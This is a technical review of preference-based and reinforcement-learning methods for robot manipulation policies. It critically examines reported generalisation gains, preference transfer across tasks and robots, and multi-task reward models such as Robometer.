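The paper's headline figure is a 58.2% relative increase in success on unseen tasks. On the real robot, success on unfamiliar tasks rose by 17 percentage points, from 30.4% with imitation to 47.7% with GRAPE. The headline figure also includes simulation. The group probably calculated it by averaging the relative gains over the kinds of novelty, first within each setting and then across simulation and the real robot, since this gives 58.2%. This method gives a lot of weight to tests with a low starting success rate. For example, the instructions about left and right contribute a gain of 133% because successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 30 attempts.

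Success on the familiar tasks improved by a similar proportion, 50%, so the relative drop from familiar to new tasks hardly changed, at 32% for imitation and 29% for GRAPE. GRAPE made the robot better at manipulation in general, and the improvement carried over to new objects and backgrounds. There is little sign that it also made the policy less sensitive to novelty. The simulated tests with unseen drinks cans, resized objects and reworded instructions are even weaker evidence of this, because the imitation policy did no worse on them than on its familiar tasks.

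The paper's "action generalization" tests also overlap heavily with the demonstrations. Five of the seven tasks involved pressing buttons or knocking things over, and the demonstrations covered both. Only folding a towel was a new kind of movement. GRAPE folded the towel in 5 of 20 attempts and step-wise DPO in 3.

### Learning from a task reward instead

Zhang's group considered ordinary reinforcement learning impractical for VLAs because it needs many live attempts and an explicit reward. A simulator provides both, and Liu and colleagues, whose results on unseen objects and tables appeared earlier, used one to fine-tune OpenVLA with PPO. The task reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate. They used preferences only in a comparison with DPO.

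Imitation stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, both on familiar scenes and on unseen objects and tables. PPO overtook the best imitation policy on the unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 simulated steps and ended 42.6% better. The 42.6% must also be a relative gain, since the gaps in the separate tests were 26 percentage points for objects and 12.5 for tables. The main PPO runs took about 42 hours each on a single graphics processor.

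The advantage differed greatly between kinds of novelty. The table gives success rates, with the relative drop from the familiar setting in brackets.

| Test | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Strong changing texture over objects and arm | 55.7% (−29%) | 63.0% (−33%) |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% (−35%) | 66.7% (−29%) |
| Unseen receptacles | 61.5% (−21%) | 75.0% (−20%) |
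| Reworded instructions | 67.2% (−14%) | 89.1% (−5%) |
| Object and plate in new positions | 56.8% (−27%) | 80.7% (−14%) |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% (−57%) | 79.7% (−15%) |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% (−63%) | 74.5% (−21%) |

The largest gains were in execution (the last three rows). PPO also succeeded more often than imitation in every visual test. Liu and colleagues describe the two as comparable on visual changes, which is true of the relative drop in success rate.

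The researchers also compared PPO with GRPO and DPO, and PPO did better than both. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts and needs no critic. The DPO version used GRAPE's trajectory-level loss but ranked attempts only by the sparse task reward, without stage costs or self-evaluation. The comparison measured how well each method learned the training task, with two runs per method, and the researchers ran only PPO and imitation on the full set of held-out tests. The results are therefore evidence that GRAPE's loss is a weak substitute for PPO when a simulator can supply rewards, but they don't show how DPO policies handle new objects.

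### Does wider coverage explain the difference?

Liu's group attributes PPO's gains in execution to wider state coverage. All the demonstrations came from a motion planner, and the imitation policy's trajectories stayed close to the planner's paths. PPO's trajectories covered more of the workspace and more gripper orientations. After a failed grasp, the PPO policy tried again, while the imitation policy carried on as if it were holding the object. Ross and Bagnell analysed this compounding of errors.

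The results fit this explanation. Trial and error brings the arm into new positions, so it should help when the object moves or the arm starts in an unusual pose. It doesn't show the camera any new table surfaces, and both policies trained with the same 16 tables. But PPO and imitation differ in much more than coverage, and Liu and colleagues did not vary coverage while keeping the algorithm fixed.

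*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) provides a partial test on the same benchmark. One version of PPO started from a fully trained imitation policy. After a million steps each, it succeeded in 87% of attempts in the familiar setting, compared with 75% for ordinary PPO. But on the execution tests it succeeded in only 51%, compared with 67% for ordinary PPO. Live experience and a task reward were evidently not enough to produce the gains in execution. A policy with fixed habits may gather a narrow range of experience, which would support the coverage explanation. The paper suggests instead that the network becomes harder to change once it has closely fitted the demonstrations. Measuring which states each version visited could help decide between these explanations.

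Other results from the study show that demonstrations need not narrow a policy permanently. Its best method trains a policy with PPO and penalises it for differing from a frozen imitation policy. The penalty fades out between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The method computes the penalty in the states the learner visits, much as DAgger queries an expert in those states, although the imitation policy is a less reliable guide there.

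| Training | Familiar setting | Execution tests | Average of all held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 46% | 62% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 77% |
| PPO with the fading penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 79% | 77% |
| PPO plus direct imitation of the demonstrations, 1 million steps | 91% | 74% | 74% |

The penalty halved the experience needed without reducing transfer, so its benefit is sample efficiency. These figures come from only one or two training runs per method, and results seem to vary between runs. For example, policies trained with a weak version of the penalty averaged 52% on the held-out tests, below the 64% of ordinary PPO at that stage.

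The imitation result in the table also qualifies the plateau at 16,000 demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations and early stopping, this policy did better than the one Liu's group had trained on 16,000. Some of the original gap between imitation and PPO therefore came from how the imitation policy was trained, but the large gap on the execution tests remained.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested coverage more directly in *PrefPI*, where they used preference training to try to push policies towards behaviour that the policies almost never showed at first, such as lifting a bowl unusually high on its way to a stove. In one experiment, they trained two versions of the same VLA on 100 synthetic demonstrations each. The average lifting height was 15 cm in both sets, but one set ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other only from 14 to 16 cm. After preference training, the policy with the wider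 range lifted the bowl to about 24 cm and still succeeded in over 85% of attempts. The other reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%. Everything else was the same, so this is good evidence that varied initial behaviour helps a policy stay competent in new states, though the experiment covers a single task and three random seeds.

### Preferences for behaviour the policy rarely shows

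PrefPI works in rounds. The policy makes a batch of attempts, a teacher picks the best of them, and the network learns two distributions: one of the preferred attempts, p⁺, and one of successful attempts in general, p. The policy for the next round exaggerates the difference between them:

$$p_w(\zeta) \propto p(\zeta)\left(\frac{p^+(\zeta)}{p(\zeta)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose 10% of all successful attempts lift the bowl high, compared with 25% of the preferred ones. With w = 1, the new policy lifts it high 25% of the time, the same as if it imitated the preferred attempts. With w = 5, the value used for the VLA, the share rises to 96%. The formula cannot give probability to a trajectory that had none before, so PrefPI relies on the network to produce slightly higher lifts than those in its training data, and on the next round of preferences to select them.

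On a real arm, 150 labelled attempts raised the height at which the robot carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. A preference for speed cut the average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success mostly stayed above 90%. In simulation, stronger steering lowered success by 20 to 30%. In one task, where the initial policy hardly varied its behaviour, success fell to about 30%.

All the objects, scenes and tasks in these tests also appear in training. "Out-of-distribution" in the paper's title refers to the robot's own behaviour, which it practises during the experiment. The results show that preferences can extend what a policy does in a familiar scene, but not whether the policy can cope with an unfamiliar one.

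Rho and colleagues also provide evidence about why DPO lagged behind PPO. Liu's group suggested two reasons: the sparse reward made it hard to tell good trajectories from bad ones, and the stored data differed from what the policy encountered during execution. In the PrefPI experiments, DPO received fresh pairs from the current policy in every round, which should largely remove the mismatch, but it still changed the policy's behaviour less than PrefPI did. GRAPE gained only 1.8 points from its second and third rounds of fresh attempts. Stale data is therefore unlikely to be DPO's only weakness, although neither experiment repeated Liu's task.

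When the starting policies already succeeded about half the time, repeatedly training them to imitate their own successful attempts worked slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks. Zhang's group did not compare GRAPE with this simpler baseline, so some of GRAPE's improvement may have come from learning from good attempts rather than from comparing them with bad ones.

### Other preference methods and their held-out tests

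Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) tuned the VLA in *NORA-1.5* on preferences without having the robot make new attempts. The VLA proposes several short action sequences for an image from the demonstrations, and a world model predicts the outcome of each. A sequence's score depends on how close the predicted outcome is to a goal image and how close the actions are to the demonstrated ones. The goal image can show the end of the task or a moment shortly after the current one. DPO then trains the VLA to prefer the higher-scoring sequences.

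The tests used a robot arm that was absent from the VLA's pretraining, but the group first recorded 1,000 demonstrations on it. The tests therefore measure generalisation to new objects and instructions, not immediate transfer to a new robot body. On ten tasks with unseen objects or instructions, success rose from 46% to 62%. On three familiar tasks, the policy already succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, and this rose to 29. The policy also grasped the wrong object slightly less often.

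The 62% came from the best of three scoring methods. Scoring by the final goal image gave 52%, and scoring only by distance to the demonstrated actions gave 47%, almost no gain. The best method would have been hard to pick in advance, because the final goal image worked better than the intermediate one in one set of simulated tests. Still, Hung and colleagues provide one of the clearer cases of preference training helping with held-out objects. All the comparisons came from stored images, which suggests that offline preference data can be useful when the scores are informative about individual actions.

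Preference training can also target a specific weakness. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much a VLA's action probabilities changed when they distorted the camera image. The probabilities changed more in successful attempts than in failed ones, so they used preference training to try to make the policy depend more on the image.

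The VISTA method draws lines on each training image to show how points in the scene are about to move. The preferred actions are those that produced this movement, and the rejected actions come from a different image, so no one has to judge which behaviour is better. DPO then trains the policy to match actions to the lines. A final stage trains the policy on ordinary images while keeping its internal representations close to those it learned with the lines.

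In VISTA, average success rose from 76.3% to 79.4% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where the policy trained on the tested tasks. CALVIN tested transfer to an unseen scene. The policy trained in three simulated environments, then had to complete sequences of five tasks in a fourth. The average number completed in a row rose negligibly for OpenVLA, from 3.31 to 3.34, and slightly for a later version that produces actions differently, from 3.87 to 4.02.

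A person can also show the robot what it should have done. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an operator take over when the robot was about to fail. The method marks the ten actions before each intervention as undesirable and the operator's corrections as desirable. Unlike DPO, it does not need two attempts from the same state. Each action a receives a value of its own:

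$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z) & \text{if the action is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - r) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(a|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o)}$$

Here z measures how far the policy has moved from the reference overall, and training increases v. OpenVLA divides each direction of movement into 256 intervals and predicts one of them, but the ordinary loss ignores how far a wrong interval is from the right one. To correct for this, the weights λ are larger for desirable actions that the policy gets badly wrong and for undesirable actions that it comes close to repeating.

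In simulation, Xia and colleagues changed the position of an object, the background or the texture of some blocks. Their method raised average success in the changed scenes from 21.3% to 28.0%, compared with 19.3% for GRAPE's loss and 22.7% for imitation of the same corrections. The training data included 20 trajectories from the changed scenes, so this was adaptation rather than transfer. The method also raised success in the original scenes from 39.3% to 45.3%, while imitating the corrections lowered it to 30.7%.

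The gains were larger on a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. Over 20 attempts per condition, success rose from 25% to 55% with the stick in new positions, from 10% to 30% with a different tablecloth, and from 25% to 55% with a stick of another colour. With GRAPE's loss, the success rates were 40%, 20% and 45%. Training again used 20 trajectories with human corrections, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether any came from the altered scenes. If none did, the results are evidence of transfer.

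## Using preferences from old tasks to learn a new one

Preference training normally starts afresh with every task. A robot that has learned from comparisons to press a button needs someone to provide new comparisons before it can learn to open a drawer. Several methods try to reuse the old judgements by carrying over a reward model, a set of preference labels or both, and then training a policy on the new task. "Zero-shot" here again means that the new task needs no new labels, although the policy still has to be trained.

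### Reward models that adapt quickly

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, looked for a reward model that a few comparisons could adjust to a new task. They used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which chooses a network's starting weights ψ by how well they work after a little further training. For each old task i, the algorithm takes a trial step of size α on that task's comparisons D<sub>i</sub> and measures the preference loss L afterwards. Training then changes ψ to reduce the total:

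$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

For example, if the old tasks differ only in where the goal is, good starting weights already represent the distance to a goal. A few comparisons are then enough to locate the new goal.

On the new task, the method trains soft actor-critic on the learned reward, as PEBBLE does. Each time new labels arrive, it resets the reward model to ψ and adapts it to all the labels collected so far. A version that instead continued from the current weights generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

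The main experiments used ten Meta-World tasks for pre-training and six others as new tasks. The agents had a twentieth of PEBBLE's label budget, ranging from 200 labels for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all of the six new tasks, while PEBBLE learned little from the same number of labels.

However, the pre-training used 1.5 million labels from a scripted teacher, with 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks. The six new tasks needed 4,900 labels in total, compared with a total budget of 98,000 for PEBBLE, so the average saving was about 15,500 labels per task. If every label took the same effort to collect, the method would need about 97 new tasks to save as many labels as the pre-training used, nearly twice as many tasks as Meta-World contains. The method makes more sense when the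 old tasks have known rewards, because a program can then generate the labels with almost no effort.

Needing fewer answers made human teachers practical. One expert user trained agents with 36 to 100 answers per task, in sessions of 22 minutes to about an hour. With 64 answers, the agent learned to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely. The pre-trained reward also led the robot to interact with objects sooner, which made the comparisons easier to judge. Late in training, the user compared a closed window with an open one, whereas with PEBBLE the user compared two arm positions that looked almost the same.

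Pre-training on the old tasks could also hurt performance on a new one. PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case of pre-training restricting the reward model too much. They also expect training a reward from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the old ones.

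They then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm, with goals in new positions. When reaching, the arm ended about 6 cm from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it left the block an average of 5.6 cm from one goal and 18.8 cm from the other, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 cm for PEBBLE. These are clear improvements, but the average distance in all four tests exceeded the researchers' limits for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

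### Copying labels from one task to another

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for labels on the new task. It matches a few labelled trajectories from an old task to unlabelled trajectories from the new one, then copies the labels across.

Comparing the trajectories directly is unreliable, since the same number may describe a button's position in one task and a drawer's in the other. PEARL instead compares distances within each task, much as one could match two unlabelled maps of a city by the distances between landmarks. This is the idea behind the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Let d<sub>s</sub> be the distance between two old trajectories and d<sub>t</sub> the distance between two new ones. The algorithm looks for the matching T that minimises

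$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|\,d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\,\big|^2\; T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

T<sub>ij</sub> is the mass that links old trajectory x<sub>i</sub> to new trajectory y<sub>j</sub>, and the masses linked to each trajectory add up to a fixed total. Finding such a matching is called optimal transport because the original problem was to move material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost.

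Suppose the old task has two expert trajectories that are 1 apart and two random ones that are 4 apart, with a distance of 6 between any expert trajectory and any random one. The new task has the same distances, with good trajectories in place of the expert ones and bad trajectories in place of the random ones. If each trajectory has a mass of 1/4, matching good with expert and bad with random costs 0. The opposite matching costs 2.25, so the algorithm picks the correct matching.

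The formula does not account for quality, though. If the good trajectories in the new task were the ones 4 apart, the optimal matching would pair them with the random trajectories and reverse every label between the two groups. PEARL therefore relies on good and bad behaviour having a similar geometry in both tasks.

Once it has a matching, PEARL computes a label for each new pair from the labels z of the old pairs:

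$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

For example, suppose each task has only two trajectories. The first new trajectory has a mass of 0.4 from the expert trajectory and 0.1 from the random one, and the second has 0.1 and 0.4. The evidence that the first is better is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the second being better. PEARL rescales such totals and rounds each to a definite preference.

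In the Meta-World experiments, the old task supplied two expert and two random trajectories, which give six comparisons. PEARL sorted the new task's segments into two clusters and drew two segments from each, so the matching was mainly needed to determine which cluster was better. Using 8 or 16 old trajectories instead of four made hardly any difference.

Some copied labels are bound to be wrong, so PEARL's reward model predicts an average reward for each step and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. It trains on the averages and on rewards sampled from the resulting distribution. An offline algorithm then trains the policy on the stored trajectories.

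Across ten pairs of tasks from Meta-World and Robomimic, another collection of manipulation tasks, the copied labels agreed with the true reward 74.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The resulting policies succeeded in 78.1% of attempts, compared with 83.8% for policies trained on scripted labels for the new task. Replacing the uncertain reward model with an ordinary one lowered success to 71.2%. Matching by internal distances also helped. On the Meta-World tasks alone, PEARL succeeded in 84.0% of attempts, compared with 38.1% when labels were copied by direct similarity between trajectories.

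Liu, Du and colleagues also report that labels were more accurate when the two tasks were more alike. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with one measure of the distance between tasks. Their Meta-World results suggest a different interpretation.

| New task | Label accuracy with button pressing as the old task | Label accuracy with tap closing as the old task |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 87.0% | 87.0% |
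| Closing a door | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 69.5% | 68.4% |

Accuracy varied by at most 6 percentage points with the choice of old task, but by up to 18.6 with the choice of new task. Good and bad trajectories may be easier to tell apart in some new tasks, whichever old task provides the labels.

The Meta-World data also gave PEARL an advantage that a robot facing a truly new task would not have. The unlabelled trajectories came from PEBBLE agents that had practised the new task using 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels. Liu, Du and colleagues hid those labels from PEARL, but the labels had already improved the behaviour in the trajectories, and an offline algorithm depends heavily on good behaviour in its data. The experiments show that PEARL can label an existing dataset with little effort, but not that it can teach a task for which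 nobody has collected useful data.

PEARL also requires both tasks to have the same set of actions, according to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026). PEARL slows down with high-dimensional inputs, and its developers report worse results on locomotion tasks that differ greatly from one another.

### Matching comparisons in a learned space

PrefO2O, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is designed to overcome the first limitation by learning a common description of behaviour before it matches anything. Each old task has its own small input network, so the shared layers can take input from robots with different numbers of joints. These layers turn each segment into a vector, and the difference between the vectors of segments A and B represents their comparison.

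A variational autoencoder compresses each of these differences into a short code and then reconstructs the difference from it. Additional losses keep the preference recoverable from the code and push the codes of different tasks towards the same average and spread. A reward model trains on the segment vectors at the same time.

PrefO2O labels comparisons on the new task by using Gromov-Wasserstein matching to link them to old ones. It weights each old comparison's label in proportion to the mass that links that comparison to the new one. For example, if three old comparisons labelled A, A and B are linked to a new one with masses of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, label A gets a weight of (0.10 + 0.06) / 0.20 = 0.8, so PrefO2O assigns A.

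It also gives each copied label a confidence weight:

$$w = p_{\max}\; e^{-D/\bar D}$$

Here p<sub>max</sub> is the winning label's share of the vote, D is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the new comparison, and D̄ is its average error on the old ones. With a share of 0.8 and an average error, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to 0.04 and the label has almost no effect on the reward model. PrefO2O also starts with batches of mostly familiar comparisons and gradually includes more unfamiliar ones. It then trains the policy with PEBBLE's training loop, starting from the pre-trained reward model.

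Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight target tasks: five from Meta-World, two from Robosuite (another simulated manipulation benchmark) and one that involves making a two-legged walker walk. They usually used three old tasks, or two if the benchmark had fewer, with 100 human labels per old task and five random seeds. PrefO2O did better than the other transfer methods on all eight targets. It also matched or exceeded both PEBBLE trained on scripted labels for the new task and soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Wang's group attributes the cases where it exceeded them to the fact that those agents had to learn from scratch.

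The comparison with earlier transfer methods is less even than it looks. Wang's group gave Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method the same 300 or so old labels that PrefO2O had, plus 100 human labels on the new task. It performed poorly, but by their own account Hejna and Sadigh had pre-trained it on 1.5 million labels, about 5,000 times as many. (Wang's group puts the original number at roughly ten thousand.) The group also altered PEARL to learn online and, when the robots differed, padded the shorter inputs with zeros, a use PEARL was not designed for. Another baseline, RL-VLM-F, got its labels from a vision-language model.

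When the old and new tasks used different robots, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Its copied labels stayed fairly accurate, while the accuracy of PEARL's fell sharply. This is good evidence that a learned description can transfer preferences between the simulated arms in the two benchmarks.

Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed:

- Without the learned space, learning was slower, less stable and usually ended at a lower level. This did the most consistent damage.
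- Without the autoencoder, or with the parts trained separately, the losses were smaller but still noticeable.
- Without the pre-trained reward model, the agents learned slowly at first but often caught up. Its main benefit was therefore sample efficiency.
- Without the familiarity-based sampling or the confidence weights, results changed little on closing a drawer or a window, and more on stacking cubes and walking, where the old labels covered the important behaviour less well.

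Policies trained this way in simulation also worked on a real Kinova arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and picked and placed an object in 6 of 10. With the altered PEARL, the arm succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at picking and placing. The exact rates are uncertain with ten attempts per task, but the difference is large.

### Using a learned reward on a different robot

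Other researchers have studied only the reward, and asked whether preferences about one robot can define a reward for another. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes RAPL, which learns a visual reward from a person's preferences between videos. In one test, the videos showed a Franka arm, and the learned reward was then used to train a policy for a Kuka arm. RAPL's reward followed the true reward more closely than the alternatives. Its network responded mainly to the objects, the goal and the point of contact, while a reward learned by the usual preference method depended more on the arm's appearance. This plausibly explains the difference, since the objects and the goal look the same whichever robot is used.

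The quality of the old data also matters. Mattson and Aribandi (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, found that earlier methods struggled to learn rewards that transferred between bodies when the videos mixed good and bad attempts, and that human feedback on the attempts helped.

Choosing the comparisons with the second robot in mind can also help. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) used a simulated Sawyer arm to ask questions about where a patient wanted a spoon, and the answers had to define a reward for a Jaco arm. Three ways of choosing questions for their value to the Jaco arm recovered the reward more accurately than a standard method that ignored that arm. The paper measured the accuracy of the reward, which is not direct evidence of how well the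 Jaco arm would feed a patient.

### Reusing knowledge of movement instead of preferences

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (June 2026), Yang, Hsu and colleagues used recorded experience without rewards or labels to pre-train a model of what a robot's body can do. They then collected new comparisons for each task, so their method, FB-PbRL, carries no preferences from one task to another.

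The model estimates how much time the agent will spend in each future state s′ if it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting less. It approximates this quantity as the product of two vectors, F(s, a, z) and B(s′), where z is a vector that specifies the task. Multiplying the time in each state by the reward there gives the total future reward, and for a suitable z this simplifies to

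$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

The policy picks the action with the highest Q. Learning a new task is then largely a matter of finding the right z, and preferences can do this. If b(σ) is the average of B over the states in segment σ, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{z^\top b(\sigma_1)}}{e^{z^\top b(\sigma_1)} + e^{z^\top b(\sigma_2)}}$$

Suppose B had only two components, forward speed and height, and that one segment averages (0.8, 0.1) and another (0.2, 0.3). The formula gives a 65% chance that the teacher prefers the first, faster segment when z = (1, 0), and a 35% chance when z = (−1, 0). Reversing z turns a preference for running forwards into one for running backwards without changing B. Real vectors have up to a few hundred components, which may not have such simple meanings.

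The experiments covered four simulated settings with four tasks each. Yang and colleagues trained one model per setting on 5 million recorded steps, then used 2,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher for each of the 16 tasks. The simple version of FB-PbRL only searches for z, while the full version also adjusts the model to the new task. The scores below are averages of the total true reward.

| Setting | Best earlier preference method | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, full version |
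|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point moving through a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Without adjustment, the general model was useful on all three walking and running bodies but was not enough in the maze. Even the full version scored only 6 in the maze when the goal was in the bottom right room, compared with 598 to 927 for the other three rooms. The recordings started in the top left and rarely reached the bottom right, so this is another case of poor coverage that the comparisons could not make up for.

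FB-PbRL needs few labels per task. In a related test on the quadruped, cutting comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. But the 16 tasks in the main experiment still used 32,000 labels in total, and no label was used for more than one task. The results show that knowledge of a body's movements transfers between goals, as long as the body and its surroundings stay the same.

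Yang and colleagues also used human labels on three manipulation datasets, with mixed results. On the two where a robot hand turned a pen, the labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. FB-PbRL still scored 70 and 89 on these, so much of that performance probably came from the recorded behaviour rather than the preferences.

### When old preferences should mislead

Copying a preference from an old task to a new one makes sense only if the same behaviour is better in both. Opening and closing a drawer involve similar positions and movements but opposite preferences. If the old task was to open the drawer, people would have preferred the segment in which it moved outwards. That comparison could closely match one from the closing task, where the copied preference would be wrong.

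PrefO2O's confidence weight would offer little protection. It falls when the votes disagree or the new comparison looks unfamiliar, but here the votes could agree about a comparison that looks familiar. Neither PEARL's pairs nor PrefO2O's five Meta-World tasks included opening and closing the same object, so the experiments did not test this problem. FB-PbRL learned opposite tasks, such as running forwards and backwards, from one pre-trained model, which was possible because it used new labels for each task.

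Older work on transferring policies shows that a mismatch in physics can also hinder learning on the new task. *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) used the same simulated pendulum for the old and new tasks but reversed the effect of the controls. An agent that started from the old policy needed far more experience than one that started from scratch. The goal of keeping the pendulum upright had not changed, so a reward that depended only on the pendulum's position would still have been correct, though one that also depended on the actions might not have been.

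When an agent learns from several old tasks, one that is a poor match for the new task can harm the result. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) tested this in a small grid game with three source environments. The effects of actions in two of them differed from those in the target by 0.01 and 0.02 on the paper's scale, and the third differed by 0.3. A method that relied on the most informative source avoided the harm. That experiment did not involve preferences, but the choice of old task also matters when learning from preferences. When PrefO2O learned from a single old task, its results depended on which task it was, though several old tasks generally worked better than one.

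Having a person label a few comparisons on the new task would help guard against bad copied labels. If the copied labels are right 75% of the time, they should agree with a reliable person on about 15 of 20 comparisons, compared with about 5 if the preferences are reversed. The method would then need some labels on the new task, but a person can provide 20 in a few minutes.

Transfer may also be easier on these benchmarks than elsewhere. Hejna and Sadigh tested a running task at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training at ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75, so the new speed was well within the old range. PrefO2O's walking task used labels from standing and running, and walking is in several respects between the two. Most of the manipulation tasks share a first step, which is moving the gripper towards an object.

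Wang and colleagues provide a clue to how much this shared structure matters. They measured what changed along the direction in PrefO2O's learned space that separates preferred from rejected behaviour. The clearest trend was in how close the gripper got to the object, and the next clearest was in how directly it moved there. Both are useful in almost any manipulation task, and neither identifies which task the robot should do. The researchers expect difficulty when a new task depends on qualities that no old task involved.

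A simple rule that prefers whichever segment brings the gripper closer to the object would be a valuable baseline, but Wang's group did not include one. If it did nearly as well as PrefO2O, the old human labels would have contributed little beyond a preference for approaching the object.

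## Reward models for many tasks, and preference labels made by machines

PEARL and PrefO2O fit a separate reward model to each new task. A more ambitious approach is to train one reward model on so many tasks and robots that it can score an unfamiliar task from a video and a written instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ROBOMETER* with a pretrained vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input.

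### How Robometer uses failed attempts

Earlier general-purpose reward models mostly learned to predict progress, the share of the task completed so far. Successful demonstrations are easy to label, because a program can raise the progress label evenly from 0 to 1. Failed attempts are harder. If a robot lifts a carrot, drops it and nudges it towards the plate, its progress at each moment is debatable. But the attempt is clearly worse than a success, so Robometer learns from comparisons as well as from progress labels.

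The training collection has about 1.06 million trajectories, from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Each labelled clip counts as a trajectory, so one long recording can supply several. For example, 216,911 of the trajectories come from 34,098 long recordings from AgiBot World, because the shorter steps within each recording count separately. The collection is therefore less varied than 1.06 million separate recordings would be.

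During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, both reduced to eight frames so that their length gives nothing away. The loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

In a successful video of T frames, the progress target for frame t is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The progress loss is the cross-entropy over ten levels of progress. The preference loss is the cross-entropy for choosing which video better follows the instruction, and the success loss penalises errors in predicting whether the task is finished.

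Liang's group collected no new human preferences. It built the pairs in three ways:

- Better and worse attempts: two videos share an instruction, but one attempt succeeded or got further than the other.
- Mismatched instructions: both videos may show competent behaviour, but only one shows the task in the instruction. The progress target for the other is 0 throughout.
- Rewound video: a program plays part of a successful video forwards and then backwards, so the carrot approaches the plate and returns to the table. The forward version is the preferred one, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

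Half of the mismatched pairs come from a single dataset, which discourages the network from learning the shortcut of recognising the right video by the look of the laboratory. Rewinding works on any successful video, but the result can differ from a real failure. For example, a dropped carrot falls and rolls instead of travelling back in the gripper as it does in a rewound video.

### Tests in six unseen scenes

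The group recorded test videos in six scenes at three institutions, and some of the robots were also absent from the training data. The test set has 976 trajectories according to the paper's text and 571 according to its breakdown. The strongest earlier model on the ranking test was RoboReward-4B, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in *ROBOREWARD* (2026).

One measure was the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. Another was how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking measure is Kendall's τ:

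$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order and N the total. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of the pairs are in the right order.

| Reward model | Correlation with time | Ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer's method with RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer without the comparison loss | 0.93 | 0.31 |
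| Robometer with the comparison loss but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Full Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Removing the comparison loss hardly affected the correlation with time but ruined the ranking. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that tests containing only successful demonstrations cannot distinguish real progress from elapsed time. On such tests, a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect correlation.

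Of the three kinds of pairs, the rewound videos mattered most. Without them, τ fell to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without the mismatched instructions and 0.59 without the pairs of better and worse attempts. Robometer compares two videos by looking at them together. When the group instead had it score each video separately and apply the Bradley-Terry formula, τ fell to 0.33.

In a smaller experiment on the simulated LIBERO tasks, adding the comparison loss raised τ on unseen tasks from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.92. The second increase may overstate the benefit of failed attempts, because the group made the failures for both training and testing by adding noise to demonstrated actions.

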